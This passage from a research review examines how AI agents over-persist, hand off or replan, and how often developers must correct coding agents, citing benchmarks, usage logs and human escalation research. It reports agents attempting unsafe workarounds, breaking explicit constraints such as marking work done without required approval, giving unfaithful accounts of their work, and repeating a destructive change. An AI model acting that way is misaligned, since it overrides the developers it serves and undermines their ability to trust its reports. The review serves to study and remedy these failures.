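| Temporary fault | 2 | The connection fails twice, then recovers | Try again and carry on |
| Missing bug | 1 | The code already works | Check this and report it |

Some tasks have temporary faults and others have persistent barriers, so an agent fails one kind if it always gives up at the first error or never gives up.

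To tell reasonable effort from over-persistence, the researchers marked the step t* at which an agent had seen enough to know what was wrong. If an administrator owns the source code, the agent must have seen a "permission denied" message and either seen who owns the files or tried and failed to change their permissions. A lost connection counts only after three failures in a row, because the temporary version of that fault fails twice. A program applied these rules, which the agents never saw, to each trajectory.

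Each run had a budget of 80 steps, which was enough for 98.5% of the runs with no fault or a temporary one. Agents could stop at any time by submitting their work marked as unverified, with an explanation of why. The researchers ran eight models with and without a tool for asking a person for help, and collected 19,371 trajectories.

Without that tool, agents gathered sufficient evidence in 98.6% of the runs with a persistent barrier, after about 7.5 steps on average. They then made another 38.9 tool calls on average, and 33.5% of the runs used up the whole budget.

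| Model | Solved with no fault | Calls after sufficient evidence | Runs that used up the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71.6% | 11.1 | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 70.6% | 10.5 | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.6% | 56.2 | 40.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 59.5 | 48.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59.8% | 66.0 | 90.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 56.9% | 67.9 | 87.1% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 51.0% | 21.9 | 0.6% |
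| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 43.1% | 14.6 | 0.6% |

Programming skill doesn't explain these differences, since the models that were best and worst at programming both stopped early. The two Qwen models usually submitted unverified work instead of using up their steps.

Agents also persisted in different ways. When the connection was lost for good, 79.3% of the calls Kimi K2.5 made after t* were exact copies of earlier calls from the same period, compared with 5.9% for Haiku 4.5. Kimi's behaviour looks like the copying of past actions found in other experiments, whereas Haiku kept trying new things that had no chance of working. Some agents also attempted unsafe workarounds, and every attempt the researchers detected under a persistent barrier came after t*.

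Some calls after t* were still useful. The rules show only that the agent could have recognised the fault by then, so it may still have had useful work to do. In a follow-up test of 100 tasks with a missing software package, one model solved at least 46 without ever asking for help, probably because it could still write a repair that it couldn't fully test. ImpasseBench counts a missing package as a persistent barrier, but such tasks made up only about 6% of the runs with persistent barriers, so they hardly affect the averages.

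### Judging a tool useless and still using it

ImpasseBench shows what information the agents had, but not how they interpreted it. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan et al., 2026) measured their interpretation with a simpler task. Agents had eight actions to answer a question that required facts from two documents. In some runs the search tool silently failed and returned paragraphs about something else. After each result, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the model in the copy whether the result was useful, so that the question could not influence the real run.

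The agents noticed that the tool was broken but did not act on it. They called its results useless 97% to 100% of the time, but after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents went on to answer at most 7% of the questions. Haiku 4.5 got five useless results in a row on 284 questions and answered only one by itself. When the harness forced it to answer, it was right on 114.

The basic instructions gave the models little reason to stop, since they didn't mention the limit on actions or that an unanswered question counted as wrong. When the researchers added both facts, the smaller models did answer, but mostly with their last action. With the budget doubled to 16 actions, these models moved their answers to the sixteenth and were no more accurate. They also didn't stop in response to a running count of useless results.

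A rule in the harness worked better. After five consecutive useless results, it removed every option except answering. This raised Haiku's average success from 50.1% to 59.8%, and all four ordinary open models improved too. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only agent whose stopping partly followed the evidence without such help, but it still used up its budget on 45% of the questions where the rule would have forced an answer.

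Both studies show that agents can persist too long even without a human message, but no user in them reported the same fault that the tools revealed. The studies therefore don't show whether agents pay more attention to people or to tools.

### A tool for asking for help

The first remedy in ImpasseBench was a handoff tool, which an agent can call to end the run and file a request describing the problem and the help it needs. The researchers also told agents to use it for lasting faults they couldn't fix themselves. This resembles some techniques for getting people to withdraw from failing projects.

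In pairs where both runs had sufficient evidence, the tool cut the share of runs that used up their budget from 34.0% to 6.7%. The average number of calls after t* fell from 38.9 to 17.5. Agents recognised the faults no sooner with the tool, so it must have changed what they did with the evidence. Kimi K2.5 changed the most, using up its budget in about 14% of runs instead of 87%.

The researchers always added the tool and the instruction together, so the benefit may have come from the instruction as much as from the tool. Testing the instruction alone would show whether the tool matters. The agents could already stop and report unverified work before either was added, so the benefit did not come from giving them that option for the first time.

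The tool also led to a few premature handoffs. When the connection failed temporarily, agents with the tool asked for help in 10 of 816 runs, although one more attempt would have worked. All ten runs submitted empty patches and failed. Nine of them came from GPT-5.6 Terra, which had never used up its budget and so had little over-persistence to reduce. The two models that handed off early carried on in 14 other runs in which the editing tool was the first to fail, and eight of those repairs passed the tests. Across all eight models, the success rate on tasks with this fault fell by only one percentage point, which could be chance.

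An agent can also stop at the right time but leave a poor account of its work. GPT-5.6 Terra, acting as a judge, rated 74.1% of the help requests as sufficient for somebody else to take over. Nearly all of the requests described the fault well, but 35.7% did not fully explain what the agent had already done or tested. *AgentAbstain* (2026), another benchmark, similarly gives no credit to an agent that silently halts partway through a task it shouldn't complete. The agent must refuse or ask for clarification.

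### A monitor in the harness

Qwen3-Coder 30B filed a help request in only 19.7% of the runs with a persistent barrier, so Chen and colleagues tried a second remedy on this model. A monitor in the harness looked for combinations of tool results, such as a refused edit, a listing that showed an administrator owned the file, and a failed attempt to change its permissions. It then combined these results in a reminder, prompted the agent to consider what work was still possible, and supplied a partly completed help request.

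The test used 102 new tasks with five kinds of persistent barrier. The handoff tool was available throughout, and the monitor raised the share of runs with a handoff from 16.3% to 42.5%. After a handoff, a script removed the fault and the agent resumed with its remaining steps. The share of tasks the agent eventually solved rose from 7.6% to 21.8%.

The reminders probably caused this improvement. When the fault was a lost connection, the monitor sent no reminders, and the agent solved 32 tasks without the monitor and 26 with it. When the agent could not change the source files, it solved 2 tasks without the monitor and 43 with it.

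The script fixed the fault at once, but in practice the gain would depend on how quickly a person could fix it. The monitor also addressed premature submission rather than endless persistence. Without it, Qwen3-Coder 30B rarely used up its budget but often submitted unverified work when asking for help would have let it finish.

On tasks without a fault, the model solved 50.3% without the monitor and 49.0% with it. The monitor sent no reminders in those runs, so the difference must have come from randomness in the model's output. Still, the sample was too small to pass the test the researchers set in advance for ruling out harm.

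### Training agents to finish

Chen and colleagues blame over-persistence on training that rewards agents for completing tasks. This is plausible because if training rewards only code that passes the tests and doesn't penalize extra steps, even a 1% chance of success makes another attempt better than stopping. The effect of the handoff tool also fits this explanation, since the tool and its instruction indicated that an unfinished task could be an acceptable result.

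But the study did not compare models trained in different ways. OpenAI presumably also rewarded the GPT-5.6 models for completing tasks, and they never used up the budget. Similar rewards can also lead agents to stop too early. *DoGBench* (2026) cites a benchmark in which, in 76.5% of runs, search agents trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour, answered before they had enough evidence. Zhang and colleagues found both errors in one such agent, Search-R1. When its search tool was broken, it answered from memory after one or two searches on 27% of questions and searched until its budget ran out on 45%.

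The evidence therefore supports the weaker claim that training agents to finish tasks does not reliably teach them when to stop. Developers could also reward handoffs, but they would have to penalise premature ones, or agents might learn to ask for help whenever a task became difficult.

### Research agents that never started again

The agents in the experiments above could identify the fault they faced. Knowing when to abandon a research project is harder, because a disappointing result may mean that the idea is wrong or that the experiment was poor. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to review the results. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data receives inputs unlike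 those it was built for.

The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, computing time and $3,000 for model use. A separate AI reviewer read each draft without seeing the work behind it, and never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. The human authors then scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

Neither agent abandoned its project in response to the reviews. They reran experiments, narrowed their claims and added caveats. The agent working on the detector had considered six approaches and rejected them all within the first 14 hours. It then set out to argue that no such detector was possible, and never resumed the search, although it had more than 100 hours left. The other agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Near the end, it tried a new method in a nine-hour experiment that failed.

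The agents quickly gave up their early ideas, often after tests on small or artificial datasets. They became persistent only once they had a paper to revise. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, so they could have afforded to start again.

Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they required each agent to deliver a paper and gave it no option to abstain. This may explain why the detector project ended in a paper about a negative result. It explains less well why the agent didn't start again, since a paper on a new approach would also have met the requirement.

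The reviews were also weaker evidence than their number suggests. Both papers were bad, so the study can't show whether the AI reviewer would have accepted a good one. If it rejected everything, the agent learned nothing new from the fifteenth rejection. Most of its verdicts were "Weak Reject", which an author could reasonably take as a reason to revise. One of the outside review tools recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave that recommendation too much weight.

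The study covered only two projects and had no people working under the same conditions, so it can't show how unusual this behaviour is. The researchers repeated the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol and again got a poor result. But that agent spent most of its time trying different hypotheses and ran out of money in just over two days, so the run isn't a second clear case of an agent that wouldn't change direction.

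### When to repair, replan or abandon

To call any of this persistence a mistake, one has to know what the agent would have gained by doing something else. Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, calculates this for an agent that discovers a problem partway through a plan. It can repair the plan, make a new one, or abandon the goal, which includes handing it to a person. The theory uses these quantities:

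- n is the number of steps left in the plan.
- d, the effective depth of the damage, is the share of those steps that are broken or depend on a broken step.
- V is the value of completing the best plan that is still available.
- Δ(d) is how much worse the repaired plan is than that best plan.
- c_R(d) and c_P are the costs of working out a repair and a new plan.
- δ_R(d) and δ_P are the changes that a repair and a new plan make, per step of the old plan.
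- σ, the stability price, is the cost that each change imposes on people or other agents who rely on the old plan.
- W is the value of abandoning the goal.

The agent should choose the largest of three values:

Repair = V − Δ(d) − c_R(d) − σ × δ_R(d) × n

Replan = V − c_P − σ × δ_P × n

Abandon = W

Deeper damage takes more work to repair and leaves a worse result, but it doesn't affect the value of a new plan. If a new plan is worth more than abandoning the goal, there is usually a threshold for the depth of damage, d, below which the agent should repair and above which it should replan.

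In a 30-step plan where each step depends on the one before, a broken step chosen at random affects 15.5 steps on average, including itself, so d is about 0.5. If the steps are independent, a broken step affects only itself.

Tewari illustrates the theory with a 30-step plan and V = 40. A new plan costs 3 to work out and makes 24 changes. A repair at d = 0.5 costs 2.6, lowers the plan's quality by 2.8 and makes 3.75 changes on average. If nobody relies on the old plan, σ is 0, and the agent should replan:

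Repair = 40 − 2.8 − 2.6 ≈ 34.6

Replan = 40 − 3 = 37

Now suppose colleagues have arranged their own work around the plan and lose 0.25 from each change. The repair is then worth about 33.6 and the new plan 40 − 3 − 6 = 31, so the agent should repair the old plan, even though a new one would be better if it didn't disturb anybody. The table gives other cases with the same assumptions, where abandoning the goal is worth 20.

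| Share of the plan affected (d) | Cost per change (σ) | Repair | Replan | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 39.4 | 37.0 | Repair |
| 0.5 | 0 | 34.6 | 37.0 | Replan |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 33.6 | 31.0 | Repair |
| 1.0 | 0.25 | 24.1 | 31.0 | Replan |
| 1.0 | 0.70 | 20.8 | 20.2 | Repair |

In the last row, the damage affects the whole plan and repairing it is still better than replacing it. Tewari calls this lock-in. It occurs when the stability price is at least

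σ_lock = [c_R(1) + Δ(1) − c_P] ÷ [n × (δ_P − δ_R(1))]

The numerator is how much worse a repair is than a new plan when everything is damaged, leaving aside the burden on others, and the denominator is how many more changes the new plan makes. Here σ_lock = (6 + 8 − 3) ÷ (24 − 7.5) ≈ 0.67. Above that value, the agent should never replace the plan with a new one. It should still fix what is wrong, and if a handoff were worth 25 instead of 20, it should abandon the badly damaged plan in the last row.

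An agent often doesn't know how deep the damage goes. Suppose each change costs 0.25, and d is equally likely to be 0.1 or 1. Without checking, the agent should repair, for an average value of about 31.7. If it knows the depth first, it can repair shallow damage and replan after deep damage, which raises the average to 35.1. A check is therefore worth up to about 3.4, but it would be worth nothing if the result couldn't change the agent's choice.

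When problems keep arising, it can be right to continue with a plan that nobody would choose now, because each change is disruptive. But repairs can also pile up and make the plan harder to work with, until replacing it is worth the disruption. The fifteen rounds of caveats in the research papers may be an example. Nobody else relied on the agents' chosen approaches, so changing them would have caused almost no disruption, which favours starting again. However, the agent with six rejected approaches may have had no promising alternative in mind.

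The theory is a guide to what researchers need to measure, but it isn't evidence about what agents do. Tewari, who works at an AI-focused investment firm, ran no experiments with agents and chose the numbers for illustration. The stability price is especially hard to measure, and a high enough value could justify almost any refusal to replan.

Even so, the calculation shows why a count of continued steps doesn't prove an error. One agent might make 40 more calls because it is finishing a sound repair, and another because it keeps trying to edit a file that only an administrator can change. ImpasseBench can classify the second agent as over-persistent because neither a repair nor a new plan can succeed without outside help. In the search experiment, the tool sometimes recovered after up to three failures, so an agent that left at the first useless result would have missed answers. The rule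 of stopping after five suited that pattern, but an agent following it would give up too early on a tool that recovers after six.

Repeating an action also doesn't prove that an agent is ignoring evidence. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared two open models on cybersecurity exercises. One made the same call at least three times in a row in 28.9% of its runs, compared with 12.4% for the other. The more repetitive model gave up in fewer than 10% of its failed runs, compared with about 40% for the other, and it solved more of the exercises. But doubling the limit on how much the models could write produced almost no additional successes, so persisting past the original limit helped neither model much.

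## What records of real use show

Benchmarks test how agents respond to messages that researchers wrote or simulated. Logs of ordinary work can show how often people need to correct an agent and what happens afterwards. For programming, the published logs give fairly good evidence of how often correction is needed, and they show that developers object to agents' work very often. But nobody has yet counted how often an agent keeps making the same mistake after an objection.

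### How often developers push back

The Stanford dataset SWE-chat comes from developers who installed Entire, a tool that saves each session with a coding agent in the project's repository. Baumann and colleagues search GitHub for public projects that contain these logs. They first released the data in April 2026, and by September the dataset contained almost 18,000 sessions from 589 users, with more than 229,000 user messages.

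A small language model, Qwen3.5-9B, read each message along with the conversation before it and gave it one of four labels.

| Label | What the user does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | Points out a mistake, supplies missing information or changes direction | Says that the agent overlooked an available data field |
| Rejection | Refuses or undoes the work | Tells the agent to revert its last change |
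| Failure report | Says that the result doesn't work | Sends a screenshot of a feature that is still broken |
| No pushback | Moves on normally | Asks for tests as well |

In sessions with Claude Code, users pushed back in 45.7% of turns, where a turn is one user message and the agent's work in response. They interrupted the agent in another 4.5%. One user asked for a change to a README file, interrupted the agent when it began running installation commands, and repeated the request word for word.

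Not all of this pushback was about agents' mistakes. It was also common in sessions that went well, since 87.5% of all sessions scored at least 50 out of 100 on an automated rating. The pushback rate reached 74% for work on visual interfaces, perhaps because people often discover what they want by looking at a first version.

The labels are also rough. Qwen3.5-9B agreed with human annotators about whether a message was pushback in 79 of 100 test cases. If it was equally likely to mislabel pushback and ordinary messages, the true rate would be about 43%. The rate would be about 25% if all 21 errors were ordinary messages labeled as pushback, and about 67% if all were missed pushback.

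*Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) reports some friction in 49.7% of 250,000 conversations with Claude. That number looks similar, but it counts whole conversations rather than turns, and the paper's definition of friction includes misunderstandings caused by a user's vague request.

### When the agent stops to ask

In SWE-chat, Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted it. By contrast, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 500,000 Claude Code sessions and found that the agent stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

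The two studies probably counted different things. Baumann and colleagues appear to have counted only calls to Claude Code's built-in tool for asking questions. Anthropic had Claude read the sessions and judge why each turn ended, so questions in ordinary replies could also count. In this analysis, Claude's most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35%). The users also differed, since Anthropic's sample was not limited to people who publish their logs.

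The studies' findings on interruptions are more consistent. Anthropic found that new users interrupted in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. Experienced users also let the agent act without approving each step more often, in over 40% of sessions compared with roughly 20% for newer users. Users who don't approve each step have to interrupt to stop an action they would otherwise have declined, so the higher interruption rate doesn't show that experienced users got worse results.

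In 32% of interruptions, or roughly 2% to 3% of turns, people stepped in to provide missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% of interruptions occurred because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic does not report what Claude did after an interruption, so the study does not show whether interrupting helped.

Users of SWE-chat often interrupted the agent just as it finished planning. In 14.7% of interrupted turns, the agent's last tool call was the one that ends Claude Code's planning mode, although such calls made up only 0.1% of all tool calls. Correcting the agent at that point discards little work because it hasn't written much code yet.

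### Broken constraints

Tang and colleagues searched two collections of logs for breakdowns between developers and agents. Of their 20,574 sessions, 5,785 came from SWE-chat, so their results are not independent of that collection. The rest came from SpecStory, a tool that exports conversations with coding assistants as text files.

GPT-5.4 read each session and extracted episodes in which the agent departed from what the developer had asked for or evidently meant. An episode counted only if the developer visibly objected or corrected the agent. A second pass discarded nearly half of the 29,896 candidates, often because the first pass had recorded the agent as doing nothing when its actions were missing from the log. This left 16,118 episodes. Two experts checked 200 of them and judged 93% genuine.

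The agent had broken an explicit constraint in 38.33% of the episodes. Some agents kept asking for confirmation after being told not to, or marked tasks as done without the approval the developer required, even after repeated pushback. Another agent was supposed to make a minimal database change to let one column hold empty values, but expanded it into a full migration.

This percentage is a share of complaints, so it doesn't measure how often agents break constraints. Measuring that would also require a count of the constraints agents kept, which developers have little reason to mention. Many of the broken constraints may also have been part of the original request. Breaking one of those is a failure to follow an instruction, which doesn't by itself show that the agent failed to update on a correction.

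GPT-5.4 attributed 73.68% of the violations to "instruction-following failure", a label it was told to use only when the agent broke a clear instruction and nothing more specific explained why. It is therefore unclear from the logs whether most of these agents overlooked the constraint or put something else first.

### Changes over time

Between February 2025 and April 2026, episodes fell by about ten per 100 user turns per year. Better agents may explain part of the drop, but the tools developers used also changed. Code-editor sessions had 13.2 episodes per 100 turns, compared with 5.1 for command-line sessions, which were concentrated in the later months. A shift from code editors to the command line would lower the overall rate even if no agent improved.

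Broken constraints made up a growing share of the episodes, both in editors and on the command line. The share involving agents' inaccurate reports about their own work also grew overall, but the increase was not statistically detectable in either setting alone.

Violations can become less frequent even as they make up a larger share of episodes. Suppose episodes fell from 10 to 6 per 100 turns while the share with a broken constraint rose from 35% to 45%. Violations would still fall from 3.5 to 2.7 per 100 turns. Agents would be getting better at following constraints, but more slowly than at everything else.

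Problems also tended to recur from one session to the next. When a session contained at least one episode, the next session in the same repository contained one 51.9% of the time, compared with 33.6% after a session without any. Every type of problem recurred in the following session more often than chance would predict, and malformed commands did so about four times as often as chance would predict.

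An agent usually starts a new session without the old conversation in its context, so earlier corrections may be lost. But some projects are harder than others, and some developers complain more readily, so corrections would recur across sessions even if agents remembered everything. A better test would compare developers who wrote a correction into the project's instruction file with developers on similar projects who only mentioned it in conversation.

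### The 91% figure

The most quoted result from Tang and colleagues is that 91.49% of resolutions required the developer to push back, which is easy to read as evidence that agents ignore people. Brinsa (2026), in *Fact Brief*, cites the figure just before writing that a policy of human oversight "can't make the agent listen".

The percentage applies only to the 1,504 episodes with a visible resolution, which are 9.33% of the total. The table gives the approximate number of episodes each percentage represents.

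| What the record showed | Episodes | Share of all episodes |
|---|---|---|
| No clear sign of a resolution | 14,614 | 90.67% |
| Agent fixed the problem after pushback | 1,376 | 8.54% |
| Developer took over | 83 | 0.51% |
| Agent fixed the problem without pushback | 45 | 0.28% |

In all 1,376 cases behind the 91.49%, the developer objected and the agent then fixed the problem, even if some fixes took more than one attempt.

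The other 90.67% also can't be assumed to be ignored corrections. GPT-5.4 used "unknown" as the default whenever it found no explicit sign of a fix, and satisfied developers often move on to the next request without comment. Its input was a short description of each episode and a few quotations that the earlier step had selected to show the breakdown, so a fix ten turns later could easily be missing. Even the Cognito case, in which the agent tried to make the same destructive change twice, is labeled "unknown".

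Agents corrected themselves in only 2.99% of the resolved episodes. The definition of an episode makes a low rate nearly inevitable, because a mistake that the agent noticed and repaired before the developer complained would normally never enter the data. To learn how often agents catch their own mistakes, researchers would have to search the logs for mistakes that no user mentioned.

Agents did somewhat better when a tool revealed the problem. Of the operational errors that were resolved, such as malformed commands, agents fixed about a fifth without pushback from the developer. The command line usually reports such an error at once, but no error message appears when an agent builds something the developer didn't want.

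### Counting repeated corrections

The most useful number would be the share of corrections that the user has to repeat:

Repeat rate = corrections the user had to give again ÷ corrections the agent had a chance to act on

Suppose a log contains 100 corrections. Users repeat 20 of them, 50 clearly work, and users move on without comment after the other 30. The failure rate is 20% if all 30 of those corrections worked, and 50% if the users had given up on repeating them. Researchers could narrow this range by checking the code that developers saved, which SWE-chat links to their sessions.

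None of these studies reports a repeat rate. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) comes closest, with data on what users wrote after they had challenged an agent's false account of its work. Excluding the first challenges, 30.71% of the remaining 661 messages still expressed dissatisfaction, versus 17.90% in a comparison sample. In one session, the agent said it had changed the code to fix a display error. The user rebuilt the program, tried it on new data and reported that it was "broken still".

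This suggests that a single objection often doesn't resolve the problem. But a later complaint can be about a different fault, and a user can complain several times about one persistent problem. The sessions also involved agents that had already misreported their work, so the rate is probably higher than in ordinary use.

Zhou and colleagues collected 142 corrections that agents violated, but don't report how many corrections from the same user worked. They say these cases can't show how often corrections fail for users in general.

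A user may repeat a message exactly even though the assistant acted on it. *RECAP* (2026), a system for recording how students program with AI, captured a student who pasted the same error message three times in 11 minutes. The assistant edited the code each time but did not diagnose the problem correctly. Its edits removed the error but caused a different one, and the fix for that brought back the original.

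The user's messages may also contain too little information. *Repair as Representational Work* (2026) examined a developer's public log in which nine messages in a row concerned a selection that kept disappearing from a list. Seven were brief reports that it still didn't work, one described exactly when the fault occurred, and the last said that it was fixed. The fix came three messages after the detailed description. Counting the messages would give eight complaints about one fault, although only one contained new information for the agent.

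A good measure would therefore separate repeated instructions from repeated failure reports. An agent that edits a file again after the user says "don't edit this file" has broken a rule it could probably have followed. But if a user says "still broken" five times, the agent may be trying hard to fix the problem and failing.

Much of the data needed to study repeated corrections already exists. The model that rated SWE-chat sessions was instructed to treat a repeated correction as a bad sign, but it combined this with everything else in a single score. Researchers could ask it to list the repeated corrections instead. They would have to use the original sessions, because a user's recorded reply may no longer make sense when a new agent takes a different path, as *SWE-WhatIf* points out.

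### Missing users and silent corrections

Both collections of logs come from developers who chose to record and publish their sessions. About 16% of the sessions in SWE-chat come from Entire's own repository, whose developers may use agents in unusual ways. SpecStory's users often work alone. *Programming by Chat* (Tang, Xu et al., 2026) found that 67.3% of the repositories in an earlier SpecStory collection had a single contributor, and that the typical project had been active on only four days. Developers in a large company may give different corrections, and their agents work on older and more complicated code.

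About 69% of the SWE-chat data comes from Claude Code. SpecStory has more data from other assistants, such as Cursor, but its files don't include which model was running. These logs are therefore poorly suited to comparing how different models respond to corrections.

Records of real use also miss corrections that users never put into words. Only 59.4% of the code that agents wrote in SWE-chat reached a saved version of the project, and users deleted most of the rest. A developer who deletes a bad function without comment has corrected the agent's work, but the agent may never find out. Tang and colleagues expect their data to miss small coding errors in particular, because a developer can often fix one faster than describe it.

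Users who give up completely are missing from SWE-chat too, because Entire publishes a session only when the developer saves some of the resulting work. Baumann and colleagues calculated that if 20% of all sessions were missing for this reason and each scored zero, the average success rating would drop from 73.2 to 58.6. Some of those users may have left because the agent kept ignoring them. If so, the repeat rate in the published sessions would be too low.

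All these logs are from programming, so they provide little evidence about agents that handle email, such as the one that deleted Summer Yue's messages. Anthropic's data avoids some of the selection problems because it covers Claude Code users who never chose to publish anything. However, Claude assigned the labels, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading the sessions to check them. Anthropic could still have Claude count repeated corrections in that data and test the accuracy of its counts on sessions from volunteers.

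## Ways to get people and agents off a failing plan

Psychologists and management researchers have tested several ways to reduce escalation of commitment in people, and most of these methods have a rough counterpart for AI agents. *Cutting Your Losses*, an article on failing technology projects, counts a project as de-escalated if managers either redirect or abandon it. By that standard, an agent that keeps its goal but changes its method has de-escalated.

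### Simonson and Staw's comparison

In 1992 Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw compared six techniques in one experiment. Participants made an investment, received bad results, and then decided how much more to spend. Different groups got different instructions. The table is based on the summary by Pala, Vriens and Vennix in *Effects of causal loop diagrams on escalating commitment*.

| What participants had to do or were told | Further investment after bad results |
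|---|---|
| List the advantages and disadvantages of every option | No reduction |
| Set minimum targets, and change policy if results miss them | Lower |
| They have less reason to worry about justifying themselves | Lower |
| Their decisions are a reliable sign of their ability | No reduction |
| Others will judge how they make the decision | Lower |
| Others will judge how well their first investment did | Higher |

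Most of this fits self-justification. People who expect to be judged on their first investment have a reason to try to rescue it, and that reason is weaker if they expect to be judged on their method instead. Careful thought alone did not help, perhaps because people can easily list the advantages of what they already wanted to do.

The results on accountability are now in doubt because later researchers failed to replicate them. They copied the original materials and procedure as closely as they could and found no effect of judging either the process or the outcome. They also found no effect with a stronger manipulation and more participants. These experiments tested only accountability, so they don't count against minimum targets or reassurance.

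Other evidence on targets suggests that it matters who sets them. In *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* (1997), Boulding and colleagues gave senior executives a failing product launch and tested five decision aids. Better information did little to reduce the executives' commitment, as did a stopping rule they had written themselves at launch. A stopping rule set for them in advance worked much better, and bringing in a new person to make the decision worked slightly better still, but no aid removed the bias completely.

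Simonson and Staw's participants set their own targets, and those targets worked. The two studies used different participants and cases, so it is hard to say why their results conflict. One possibility is that people who write their own rule choose a lenient one, or find an excuse not to apply it.

Pala and colleagues tested two gentler aids on business students who had backed a supermarket's discounting strategy. After bad results, students with no aid invested about €624,000 of a possible €1 million. Those given a list of important factors invested €489,000, and those given a diagram of how the factors affected one another invested €433,000. Only the diagram group's reduction was statistically significant compared with no aid, but that group did not invest reliably less than the list group. The experiment therefore gives some support to showing people the relevant factors, but it doesn't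 show that explaining how they affect one another helps further.

### Replacing the person in charge

*Escalation at the credit window* (Staw, Barsade and Koput, 1997) looked for the effect of responsibility in bank records. When a loan goes bad, a bank has to recognise the expected loss and eventually write the loan off. If executives delay this because they approved the loans, new executives should recognise more of the losses. As expected, turnover among senior managers predicted both larger provisions for losses and more write-offs.

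There are other possible explanations besides self-justification. Losses that a new executive declares in the first few months are blamed on the predecessor, and declaring them early makes the following years look better. A bank may also replace its managers because its loans are failing, in which case it might have written off the loans even without new managers.

Experiments give weaker support. Schultze and Schulz-Hardt's 2022 study tested whether a change of responsibility reduces escalation, and FORRT records it as a mixed replication. Dunegan, Barton and Duchon studied a working organisation and found conditional support for separating the two decisions. They found no support for another common piece of advice, lowering the risk that the project will fail.

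In software projects, the push to change course often comes from outside the team. Keil and Robey (1999), in *Turning Around Troubled Software Projects*, interviewed 42 information systems auditors about projects that managers had turned around or stopped. In most cases, senior managers, internal auditors or outside consultants had started the change. Auditors may overrate their own role, but the finding is plausible because a project team has more to lose from admitting the problem.

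*Cutting Your Losses* uses the troubled baggage-handling system at Denver International Airport to divide getting off a failing plan into four stages. Managers recognise the problem, re-examine the course they chose, search for an alternative, and carry out the change. A warning mainly helps with the first stage. After repeated rejections, the research agents described earlier mostly revised their papers instead of searching for another approach.

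### The nearest counterparts for agents

| Technique for people | Counterpart for agents | Has anyone measured it? |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping rule fixed in advance by someone else | The harness forces a decision after a set number of useless results | Yes, with higher success on search tasks |
| Targets that people set for themselves | The agent writes down at the start what would make it drop its plan | Apparently not |
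| Making failure less threatening | A handoff tool and an instruction to use it | Yes, with far fewer wasted steps |
| Judging the process instead of the outcome | Training on individual decisions, not just on whether the final code passes | Partly |
| New decision-maker | A fresh context or another model | Only indirectly |
| Outside reviewer | A second model that reads the agent's work and objects | Yes, in programming |

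A fixed stopping rule carries over best from people to agents. When a search tool was broken, forcing agents to answer after five useless results raised their success, but a running count of those results did not make the smaller models stop. The executives in the product-launch study also responded to a fixed rule but hardly at all to better information. Such a rule takes the decision away from the person or agent having trouble with it, so it can work whatever the cause of the trouble.

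The handoff tool resembles reassurance less closely. It sharply reduced over-persistence, but nothing suggests that the agents had been afraid of looking incompetent.

An agent could also set its own stopping rule, which would be easy to test. Before starting, it would write down a result that should make it abandon its approach, such as the same test still failing after three different fixes. One group of agents would have only the written rule, while the harness would enforce the rule for another group. If agents behaved like the executives, only the enforced rule would make much difference. The TellOnce results give some reason to expect this, because its checks reduced violations more than the text of the rules did.

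### Opera, a reviewer that follows up

*Opera* (Mei, Hu and colleagues, September 2026) presents an automatic reviewer that keeps each correction open until the problem is gone. Most automatic reviewers comment on an agent's work without following up.

Opera sits between the harness and the agent's model. A second model, called the critic, reads the task and the agent's recent steps but cannot run commands or open files. It reviews the work every five turns, or every ten on longer tasks. It also steps in when the agent repeats itself, fails three commands in a row, goes six actions without a successful edit, or tries to finish. In most reviews it lets the agent carry on.

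If the critic finds a problem, it writes a note that gives the evidence, the smallest correction that would help, and a criterion for deciding whether the problem is solved. A separate call to the same model then audits the note and can only accept or reject it. The agent has at most one open note at a time. The critic can improve its advice as the work goes on, but the criterion stays fixed. A note closes only after another audit finds that the agent has met the criterion.

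Opera therefore records two things that a single review would combine: whether the agent tried the correction (adherence) and whether the original problem is gone (resolution). In one task, an agent had to improve the error message that a web browser shows when it can't start a program. The agent attached the new message to the wrong kind of error. After the critic pointed this out, the agent moved it to the right one, but a test showed that a required hint was still missing. The code required the error text to match a phrase exactly, but the real text had an extra word in front. Opera kept the note open, the critic explained the new fault, and the agent fixed it. Three runs without a critic had all failed this task.

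Mei and colleagues tested Opera with four models as agents and GPT-5.6 Sol as the critic. The largest gains in tasks solved were 12.4 percentage points on Terminal-Bench 2.1 (a set of command-line tasks), 15.0 points on 100 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, and 8.9 points on DeepSWE. The table gives the results for one agent, Qwen3.8-27B.

| Version | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SWE-Bench Pro | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|---|
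| No critic | 65.9% | 75.3% | 32.4% |
| Best competing critic | 71.9% | 78.7% | 39.5% |
| Opera without its audits | 68.5% | 78.3% | 36.9% |
| Full Opera | 73.8% | 79.3% | 41.3% |

Having a critic clearly helped. It is less clear that following up did, because Opera led the best competitor by 0.6 to 1.9 points, while its own scores varied by 2 to 4 points between runs. The ablation tests removed the audits and some types of advice, but never the follow-up itself. Testing a version that delivers the same audited notes without following up on them would show whether follow-up helps.

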